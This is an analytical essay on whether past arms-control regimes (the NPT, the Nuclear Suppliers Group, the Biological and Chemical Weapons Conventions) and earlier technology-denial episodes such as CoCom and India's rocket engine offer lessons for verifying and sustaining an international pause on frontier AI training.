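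India took advantage of this competition between suppliers. In July 1955 the head of its nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to set up another research reactor near Bombay. India then neither confirmed nor denied that it had reached a deal with the Soviet Union. Gheorghe uses arithmetic to show why buyers benefit from having more suppliers. A buyer that pits four suppliers against each other at a time can choose among 210 groups of four if there are ten suppliers, but only five groups if there are five.

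After India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments agree on what they will sell and to whom. The group restricted sales of the most sensitive plants, which enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel, and set tighter conditions for selling reactors. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974 (about one every four years), two from 1975 to 1990 (one every eight years) and one in the 24 years from 1991 to 2014.

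Gheorghe argues that sellers of nuclear technology hold back only if the great powers make them, and that the great powers' ability to do this depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete. Control should be strongest with one dominant power and weakest with several intense rivals. Gheorghe also expects several mild rivals to control the market better than two intense ones. This fits the early Cold War, when the two superpowers failed to control the trade. For an AI pause, the theory implies that relations between the United States and China might matter more than the arrival of a third power.

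The dates fit other explanations too. The NPT took effect only five years before the suppliers began to organise, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The countries that wanted the bomb most may already have had it by 1974. And the United States and Britain, two of the first seven nuclear-armed states, did not rely on the nuclear market.

### The holdouts and the one withdrawal

India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair to countries without recognised arsenals. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell India civil nuclear technology anyway. India kept its nuclear weapons and still got much of what other countries had received for agreeing not to build them. Other governments may have learned from the exemption that a country that is important enough can stay out of the treaty and eventually get better terms than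 a member.

Pakistan, which built its weapons in response to India's, did more direct damage. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied North Korea with complete centrifuges for enriching uranium, along with parts and designs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). Western governments broke up the network in 2003, but it remains unclear how much senior Pakistani officials knew about it. Pakistan, which was outside the regime, had become a source of supply that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not control. A holdout from an AI pause could become a similar source much more easily, by publishing its models.

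The damage Israel has done to the non-proliferation regime has been mostly political. Its neighbours have objected for decades that the treaty binds them while Israel stays outside it, and the draft document at the 2026 review conference had a separate section on the Middle East.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. It is the only country to have withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. That record slightly overstates the treaty's success, because North Korea started work on its bomb while it was a member. Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in 1992, which gave other governments 14 years' warning before the first test. A deal froze plutonium production for eight of those years,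 but they did not stop the programme.

South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after which inspectors checked its account of the program. By then the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. South Africa had fewer enemies to deter, and its rulers may not have wanted to leave the bombs to their successors.

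None of these cases set off a general collapse, probably because each gave only a few neighbours a new reason to build a bomb. India's bomb gave Pakistan such a reason, but not Mexico or Norway. *Durable institution under fire* attributes the regime's long-term success to wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and fairness, and argues that a world dominated by one or two powers helped to sustain them. That help may be fading. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) lists the pressures on this year's conference, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran's own violations, China's growing arsenal and the end of limits on American and Russian weapons.

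### Why most countries never built one

Lack of interest must explain a large part of the restraint. Gheorghe counts only 24 countries that had sought nuclear weapons, or the means to build them at short notice, by 2014. Well over 150 others never seriously tried. Many of these had no nuclear industry, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civil industry does not usually lead to a bomb either. Some governments may have lost interest because export controls and inspections made success unlikely.

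Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The treaty's own effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. A country that never wanted the bomb can sign without giving anything up, while one that does want it may sign under pressure from allies and then be constrained by inspections. Both appear in the data as members without weapons, but the treaty changed only the second country's behaviour.

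Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. It would still be wrong if members differed from non-members in some way that Fuhrmann and Lupu could not measure, and governments that want nuclear weapons have a strong reason to hide it.

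The evidence on security guarantees is more circumstantial. The CIA expected West German interest in a national bomb to rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Of the five countries in the table that never built weapons, all but Sweden were under American protection. China, India and Israel, which did build them, had no comparable guarantee. But Britain and France built weapons even though they were American allies.

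Supply controls probably mattered most for the minority of states that wanted weapons. Between 1975 and 1980, 12 countries were seeking nuclear weapons or the ability to make them quickly, or already had that ability. Only two states acquired weapons between 1975 and 1990. Gheorghe thinks many more would have succeeded without the suppliers' group. *Market of Doom* gives Brazil and Iraq as examples of latecomers whose requests suppliers jointly refused.

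### A treaty for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could start buying again. The export rule copies Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards.

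Belfield would build this up in four steps:

1. Give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners in a registry, starting with reports from just six companies.
2. Hold the last recorded owner responsible if a chip goes missing, and audit suppliers at random.
3. Require security features in the chips themselves, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Cut off countries that stay outside the agency.

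The rules would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips. They would also need few participants, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Belfield places those companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls civil goods with nuclear uses that each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Participants would have a reason to enforce the chip rules, because a "compute haven" with no standards could undercut their own firms.

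Compliant countries could keep training frontier models under the agreement, so it would not be a pause. It could slow the growth in the number of states able to build them, and its members could later add a training cap to the standards.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent the hierarchy, and that China might see it as hostile. Belfield answered the smuggling concern in 2024 by saying that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which makes this answer much weaker.

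China's role is a more basic difference from the nuclear case. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas Belfield thinks the AI agency would most likely consist of American allies, without China. If Gheorghe is right that sellers stay united only when the great powers cooperate, a chip agreement aimed at China, one of the two leading AI powers, would lack the condition that made the nuclear version work, though it might still restrain other states.

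### Plutonium and chips compared

Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium. The IAEA estimates that about eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, so even a small theft is serious, whereas a frontier training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Plutonium also lasts for thousands of years, but Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date, so a country that loses access to new chips falls behind.

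A pause would weaken that last advantage. Old chips become inadequate because the frontier keeps moving, and a pause would hold the frontier in place. A hidden stock of chips large enough to train a model beyond that frontier would remain sufficient for as long as the chips worked, and better algorithms would make it more useful every year. A chip embargo is therefore more effective against a country trying to keep up in a race than against one preparing to break out of a pause.

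Inspectors would also learn less from examining chips than from sampling uranium. Uranium for most power reactors is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and weapons use uranium that is about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell from a sample how far a country has enriched it. The same AI chips can run models for customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

The largest difference may be in demand. A country without nuclear weapons gives up some security and prestige, but its power stations and hospitals can still use nuclear technology. Frontier AI is itself a commercial product with civilian uses, so many more governments are likely to want it. Belfield's agency would try to reduce this demand by sharing access and benefits, as the NPT does with reactors.

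### How many holdouts a pause could survive

The non-proliferation regime could still be worth having after four failures, because the danger from nuclear weapons grows with the number of countries that have them. Suppose each nuclear-armed state has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in any year. Holding the number of such states at nine instead of 25 would cut the annual chance of at least one war from 22 per cent to 9 per cent, a reduction of more than half.

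Now suppose that each country training AI without limits has a 50 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. With 25 such countries, a catastrophe is almost certain. With nine, the chance is still 99.8 per cent, and with one it is 50 per cent. Reducing the number of countries therefore lowers the risk very little until almost none remain. The percentages are invented, but the contrast with nuclear weapons holds whenever even one such country is very dangerous.

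A holdout far behind in AI might add no more risk to a pause than a small nuclear arsenal adds to the world, and export controls could help keep it behind. The NPT is a much less useful guide to dealing with a strong holdout, because it let the strongest nuclear states keep their weapons, whereas a pause would require the leading AI states to stop.

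## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban on a widely available capability

Any country with a modest drug or vaccine industry already has much of the equipment and many of the trained people needed to make biological weapons. These weapons require nothing as scarce as the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, bans them but provides no inspectors. It is a useful precedent for an AI pause that dozens of states could break.

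### What the treaty bans and who has joined

Members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that peaceful work does not justify. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. A company may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, and an army may study one to protect its soldiers, but neither may do so to prepare an attack. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that the rule covers even germs and toxins that nobody has discovered yet. But compliance depends on what people intend to do with their work, which an inspector cannot see.

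The treaty has 189 members, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United Nations (2024) counted 187 members and ten states outside the treaty. Two of those ten, Comoros and Kiribati, joined in 2025. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts the new total at 190, which seems to be one too many. The eight states still outside are Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria.

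A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes. Russia complained in 2022 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its request for an investigation. The treaty has a permanent staff of about four people, who organise meetings and collect members' reports on their laboratories.

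### Why inspectors would struggle

The equipment that makes medicines can also make biological weapons, so an inspector learns very little from finding it. Officials once considered restricting breweries. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible because the equipment has both uses.

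A weapons programme can also fit into a small site that looks much like thousands of legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 laboratories and factories could do weapons work and ten of them are doing it. Inspectors flag nine of the ten, but they also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other sites. That produces about 500 false alarms, so a flagged site has less than a 2 per cent chance of doing weapons work. If only 20 sites in the world could do the work and one was doing it, inspectors with the same error rates would give a flagged site about a 50 per cent chance. These results are the same whether the sites belong to two governments or to 100.

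Secrecy makes inspectors' access harder to negotiate. Drug companies worry that inspectors will steal valuable production methods. Governments worry that a visit to a biodefence laboratory will reveal which diseases they cannot protect their soldiers against. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between catching cheats and exposing secrets.

### The Soviet programme

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty at first but changed its position in 1971 and then settled the final text with the United States, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet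 Union*.

Soviet leaders, meanwhile, were violating the ban they had agreed to. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how they decided, at about the time the Americans stopped, to build a large programme around the new biotechnology. The programme included five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the Soviet Union and then Russia violated the treaty for nearly two decades. No other known programme came close in capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*.

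Outsiders had one strong hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not investigate there until 1992. Other governments learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to help expose a secret AI project, because a large one needs many staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, yet its first defection came 14 years after the treaty took effect. An AI whistleblower might act sooner, since the Soviet Union controlled foreign travel and was unusually hard to leave, while an AI researcher today could leak a document in seconds. But in Gan's model the response window is about a year at most, so a whistleblower who waited two years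 would be too late.

The treaty's large membership did not cause this violation. One of the two states that settled the text broke it, and a treaty between those two alone would have given them no better means of checking compliance. Russia, the United States and Britain tried inspections among just the three of them, agreeing in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years because they could not agree on rules for entering military laboratories.

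### How the inspection protocol failed

In the 1990s the BWC's members tried to add inspections through a legally binding protocol. The draft would have created an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared sites and could investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001, states still disagreed about export controls and how extensive the visits should be, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*.

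That July the United States rejected the draft. It said the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. It also opposed further work on the protocol, and the other members did not continue without the United States.

The American objection had some merit, because a weapons programme can easily pass for a medical one. But inspections can deter cheating even if they often miss it. In Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough, and a government considering a secret biological programme might also find that risk too high. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that the US administration was divided over whether verification was impossible, and that it never seriously studied alternatives.

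They add that some states that had seemed to stall the negotiations later strongly supported verification. A cynical explanation is that once the United States was sure to block inspections, these states could support them without ever having to accept them. If so, fewer governments really supported the protocol in 2001 than now regret its failure.

The stalemate lasted two decades and continued after the administration that started it left office. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) describes how the next president also avoided the protocol. One powerful government's refusal was enough to stop the talks, and this could have happened as easily with three members as with more than 100. The dispute over export controls did depend on wide membership, because it set countries that sell biological equipment against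 countries that want to buy it.

### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification returned to the agenda. The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block its report. The group failed to finish its work in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

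By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, 93.5 per cent of the draft report (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026), but no part of the text commits anyone until they have agreed all of it. On the first day of the session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and in February it had tried to limit verification to the treaty's core bans on having weapons. Other governments wanted verification to cover more, and some wanted it to include the promise to share peaceful technology.

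Export controls also remain in dispute after 25 years, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes. The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

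Success in December would still not produce inspections. Delegates agree that the 2027 conference should create another group to discuss possible verification measures.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, who were used to American opposition, and Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. The United States later invited other countries to join but published no plan. At an event in Geneva that December, a senior American official suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench reports that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

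Little seems to have come of the proposal since. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session do not mention it. AI might help to spot odd patterns in published research or trade records, but it would face the same difficulty as a human inspector, because a laboratory that complies with the convention and one that violates it can produce nearly identical data.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

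The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers another widely available capability, since dozens of countries have chemical industries that could make such weapons. It nevertheless has a large inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
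| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories |
| Checking a suspicious site | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto | Any member can request an inspection at short notice |
| Best-known violation | The Soviet programme | Syria's use of sarin and chlorine after joining |

The two treaties have nearly the same membership, so differences between the weapons better explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, and making that much takes particular ingredients and fairly large factories. Both treaties ban weapons by purpose, but the chemical treaty also lists the most worrying chemicals and makes members declare sites that handle more than a set amount. Inspectors can then compare the declarations with what they find.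 Germs multiply, so the amount at a site is a much weaker guide to what its owner could do.

Politics also helped the chemical treaty. The American chemical industry supported it and worked on its inspection rules, while drug companies resisted routine visits under the biological protocol. Several governments had large chemical stockpiles that others wanted to see destroyed. Inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023.

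Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have serious weaknesses. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a large stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Still, inspectors found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration that other governments could act on, and the BWC has no inspectors to do the same.

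### Did wide capability make the treaty weak?

One possible explanation for the BWC's weakness is the number of countries that could make biological weapons. Thomas Countryman, then a senior US official, said the weapons were within reach of more actors than ever when he urged members to strengthen the treaty in *Together We Can Take Decisive Action to Strengthen BWC Implementation* (2016). In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that each extra participant makes an agreement harder to reach, and that early talks on AI should therefore stay outside the United Nations. Consensus among 189 governments is certainly hard to reach. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting a text, all 189 would accept it only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for two governments.

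The treaty's history does not fit this explanation well. It lacked inspections from the beginning, when few states had programmes and the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating its wording between themselves. The Soviet Union was generally hostile to foreign inspectors at the time. The Americans and the British had already decided to give up their own weapons, so they had less reason to insist on a way to detect cheating.

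The ban has probably survived without inspectors because there is little demand for biological weapons. Lewis describes them as "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own side. A government that wants to deter its enemies has better options. CBW Events credits the treaty itself with a major part in keeping the weapons from becoming widespread. The effects of low demand and of the treaty are hard to separate, as they are with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

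Some demand for biological weapons persisted under the ban. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth a great deal of money, and South Africa ran a smaller programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the convention. The US government accuses Russia and North Korea of having programmes today, which both deny. More members may have cheated than anyone knows. If the Soviet programme, with about 50 sites, could stay largely hidden for well over a decade, a programme with a single site might never be discovered.

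Wide membership seems to have mattered most when members tried to add inspections to the BWC. The nuclear and chemical treaties also have about 190 members each, but their negotiators agreed on inspections before most of those countries joined. Countries deciding later whether to join could accept the rules or stay out, but could not rewrite them. The BWC's members are trying to add inspections to a treaty that nearly every country has already joined, so every government with an objection takes part in the negotiations.

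### If dozens of states could train frontier AI

Training a frontier model is currently more like making chemical weapons than biological ones. It takes a large site full of equipment that inspectors can count, and a cap on compute would work rather like the thresholds in the chemical weapons treaty. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, training could become more like making biological weapons. The key change would come when a dangerous training run could fit in a facility too small for outsiders to find. *How to Catch a GPU* puts that size at about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

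A treaty might work with 40 capable states if each still needed a site larger than that, though 40 governments would have to admit inspectors. It would run into serious trouble with only two states if either could train a dangerous model in a rented warehouse. Cheaper training would probably increase the number of capable states and shrink the sites they need at the same time. If a pause then failed, people might blame the number of states for a problem caused mostly by the smaller sites.

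A pause among dozens of states could not count on the lack of demand that has helped the BWC. Most governments gave up a weapon they had little use for and kept all of peaceful biology, whereas a compute cap would stop a company from training a large model to discover medicines. Many more governments might sign an AI treaty that copied the BWC's general purpose criterion and banned only training for hostile purposes, but that treaty would not be a pause. A model trained for harmless work can still help someone launch a cyberattack, or behave in ways its developers never intended.

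Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that most AI risk, unlike nuclear arsenals, is not confined to a few states and known places. As evidence, Yang cites the rise of Chinese models from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between February and September 2026. This shows how quickly the use of AI spreads across borders, but the models still came from China. A pause on training them would need only China's agreement, although it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

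Governments may tolerate more inspection when they are more frightened. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster, and expects a similar belief about AI to make them care less about sovereignty. Few governments seem to have felt that way about biological weapons in 1972. A serious AI accident might persuade dozens of governments at once to accept inspections, but one state can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. A secret training run could be dangerous even if its owners never meant to attack anyone, whereas the secret Soviet arsenal did limited damage as long as nobody used it.

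The BWC gives negotiators a reason to act while only two states can train frontier AI, even if a pause between two states would be no easier to keep. They could write the inspection rules before most other countries had a say. If they signed a pause now and left inspections for later, they might have to negotiate with every state that had since gained that ability, any of which could refuse to change the treaty.

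## Whether denying technology creates independent industries

Governments that wanted a lasting pause could refuse to sell the technology needed for frontier AI to states that can't yet build it, so that no more states become able to break the pause. Nuclear suppliers did something similar after India's 1974 test. Critics object that denial defeats itself, because a state that cannot buy a technology will learn to make it, and suppliers can then no longer cut that state off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that even the possibility of denial has driven allies and rivals to build alternatives.

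How much this matters for a pause depends on how long the substitute takes to develop and how good it is. Past substitutes have taken from about a year to more than 20 years.

### India's rocket engine

In the late 1980s, India wanted a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, to launch heavy communications satellites. These engines get more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, Japan apparently refused to share its engine technology, talks about an American engine failed, and France asked for 10 billion rupees, which India's finance ministry would not pay. In 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India two engines and the know-how to make more.

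The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles. In May 1992 it banned American trade with Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency, ISRO, for two years, according to a report kept by the Federation of American Scientists. According to The Week (2026), Russia suspended the contract in October 1993 and sold India seven finished engines without the know-how to build them. FlightGlobal reported that India then spent almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 on developing the rocket that would use these engines, and also sped up work on its own engine.

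The rocket first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine. India's own engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded on 5 January 2014, when it put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into orbit, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India (2014). Ghoshal, in *India’s GSLV Mark III*, describes the technology as two decades late and says the rocket was still too weak for larger satellites. A bigger Indian engine began to solve that problem in 2017.

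The denial probably caused only part of those two decades, because India would also have needed time to learn to make the Russian engine. France agreed to share its Viking engine technology in 1974, and the Indian version first flew in 1993. If the Russian technology had also taken 19 years, an Indian-made engine would have flown in 2010, only four years earlier than it did. India had more experience by the 1990s, so it might have learned faster. Deccan Chronicle blames the delay on both the American embargo and the 1994 arrest of the cryogenic project's head on spying charges that later proved false.

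### India's supercomputers

India was much faster to replace the American supercomputers it couldn't buy. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell it a Cray Y-MP on the grounds that the machine could have military uses, according to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998). India set up a research centre, C-DAC, in 1988. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, reports that the centre had about $12 million and three years to build a computer capable of 1,000 megaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations per second.

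C-DAC delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991. It linked many British Inmos processors. A version with 256 processors could reach 1,000 megaflops in theory but reached only 100 to 200 in practice, according to an Internet-in-a-Box copy of Wikipedia's article. The machine was cheap, at about $350,000, and C-DAC sold some abroad, including to Russia.

India got around the refusal in three years partly because it could still buy the processors. It still depended on them in 2022, when the fastest PARAM, ranked 163rd in the world, ran on chips from the American company Nvidia. Supporters of the American policy nevertheless counted PARAM as a success for denial, because the policy had forced India to spend time and money building its own machine.

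Ordinary computers were overtaking the controls anyway. American supercomputer rules applied from 100 megaflops, and experts expected desktop machines to pass that level in 1991, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A fixed compute cap could face the same problem.

### Chinese satellites and the space station

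In the 1990s, Chinese rockets launched American-made satellites. After three launches failed, the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, recommended improvements to the rockets. In 1999, the Cox Report, from a committee of the US House of Representatives, charged that this advice could also improve China's missiles (Via Satellite, 2007). That year, American law began treating all commercial satellites and their parts as munitions.

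Chinese operators responded by buying European satellites, according to The Space Review. The French manufacturer Alcatel's share of the world market rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004, while the American share fell from an average of 83 per cent to 50, as Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports. CSIS discusses another count that puts the American share before the change at only 63 per cent. An industry association that was lobbying for looser rules estimated that American satellite makers lost $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. The Space Review attributes a significant part of the decline to the rules, but not all of it.

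China was also developing its own communications satellites. It launched one for Nigeria in 2007, which broke down the following year, and later sold others to Venezuela, Pakistan and Bolivia. By then, European sales had spared China most of the delay that the American rules might have caused.

Exclusion by the United States cannot have been China's original reason for building its own space station, though it may have strengthened China's determination or removed a cheaper alternative. China approved the programme that led to the station, Tiangong, in 1992. The United States kept China out of the International Space Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with the Chinese government without special permission. China finished Tiangong in 2022.

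### South Korea and the three chemicals

Japan's dispute with South Korea in 2019 was a much shorter test. On 4 July Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals used to make chips and screens (EY 2019). Japan cited concerns about South Korea's export controls, but the two countries were also quarrelling over compensation for wartime labour. In the first five months of the year South Korea had bought $144 million of the chemicals from Japan. Japan supplied 94 per cent of South Korea's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its photoresist imports and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride imports, according to the Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history*.

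Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by about 90 per cent, but its exports of the other two chemicals held up. South Korean firms bought more from other countries, such as Belgium. By June 2020 the South Korean company SK Materials had also built a plant with a capacity of 15 tons, according to Aju Business Daily.

Photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid used to print circuits, was harder to replace. Three Japanese companies controlled about 90 per cent of the type used for the most advanced chips, according to The Japan Times (2019). SK Materials planned to make an older type from 2022. South Korea's chipmakers never had to do without the Japanese product, because Japan kept approving exports and in December 2019 began allowing licences covering three years of supplies (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Japan lifted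 the remaining special restrictions in 2023.

South Korea quickly replaced the chemical it could already get elsewhere but still depended on Japan for the one it couldn't. Japan lost sales and did not stop South Korea's chip production.

### Soviet computing under CoCom

The Soviet Union had far more scientists than India or South Korea, but it still failed to catch up in computing. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. Its lists of restricted technology included computers, software and machine tools.

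Soviet engineers completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe in 1951, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). But the Soviet Union probably built no more than 1,000 computers in its Ural-10 family, which went into production in 1965. IBM had made more than 35,000 of its rival System/360 computers by 1970. Soviet leaders then decided to copy the IBM design with help from their East European allies, and they displayed six models of the copy, called Ryad, in 1973. Most of the accompanying printers, disks and other equipment were at the level IBM had reached in the mid-1960s.

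Estimates of the Soviet lag in the mid-1980s vary widely. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites a Pentagon estimate of four to six years in microelectronics, compared with 10 to 12 years a decade earlier. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reports that experts put the lag at five to ten years or more for information technology generally, and Wellman (1989), in *A Chip in the Curtain*, gives 10 to 15 years for computers. These estimates measure somewhat different things. The Soviet Union could steal a good chip design and still make very few computers. In 1984 a Soviet trade organisation quoted a visiting American $17,000 for its version of an Apple computer, roughly ten times the price of the original.

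Much restricted technology got past CoCom's controls. A CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some Western companies willingly sold restricted equipment, including Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, whose milling machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. In computing, Goodman writes, a factory's main target was the number of central processors it built, so it had little reason to supply good printers or help customers. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used it three hours a day instead of the expected 15. Soviet leaders also chose much of their isolation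 by restricting their own specialists' travel.

Nobody has convincingly separated CoCom's effect from these failings. The historian Philip Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, but the Hoover Institution notes that studies looking for a significant effect found no substantial evidence of one. Pentagon studies estimated that access to the denied technology would have saved the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year. A National Academies panel questioned those figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year.

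### Comparing the results

The delays in this table are rough judgements, because they depend on what each country would have achieved if it had been free to buy the technology.

| Case | Delay gained | Cost to the target | Final independence | Sales lost by the denying states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's rocket engine, from 1992 | Roughly 4 to 20 years | Part of a large rocket programme | High: its own engine from 2014 | Small, since Russia still sold seven engines |
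| India's supercomputers, from the late 1980s | About 3 years | About $12 million at first | Low: its own designs, but foreign processors | Probably a few large machines |
| Chinese satellites and space station, from 1999 | Little for satellites; unknown for the station | Unknown | High | Up to $20.8 billion over ten years, by an industry estimate |
| South Korea's chip chemicals, 2019–23 | No halt to chip production | New plants and suppliers | Mixed: hydrogen fluoride but not the best photoresist | About 90% of hydrogen fluoride exports at first |
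| Soviet computing, 1949–94 | Unknown, within a total lag of about 4 to 15 years | Up to $1 billion a year for the military, by a disputed estimate | Moderate: its own factories, but copied designs and stolen technology | Unknown; total cost of $9.3 billion a year to US exporters, by one estimate |

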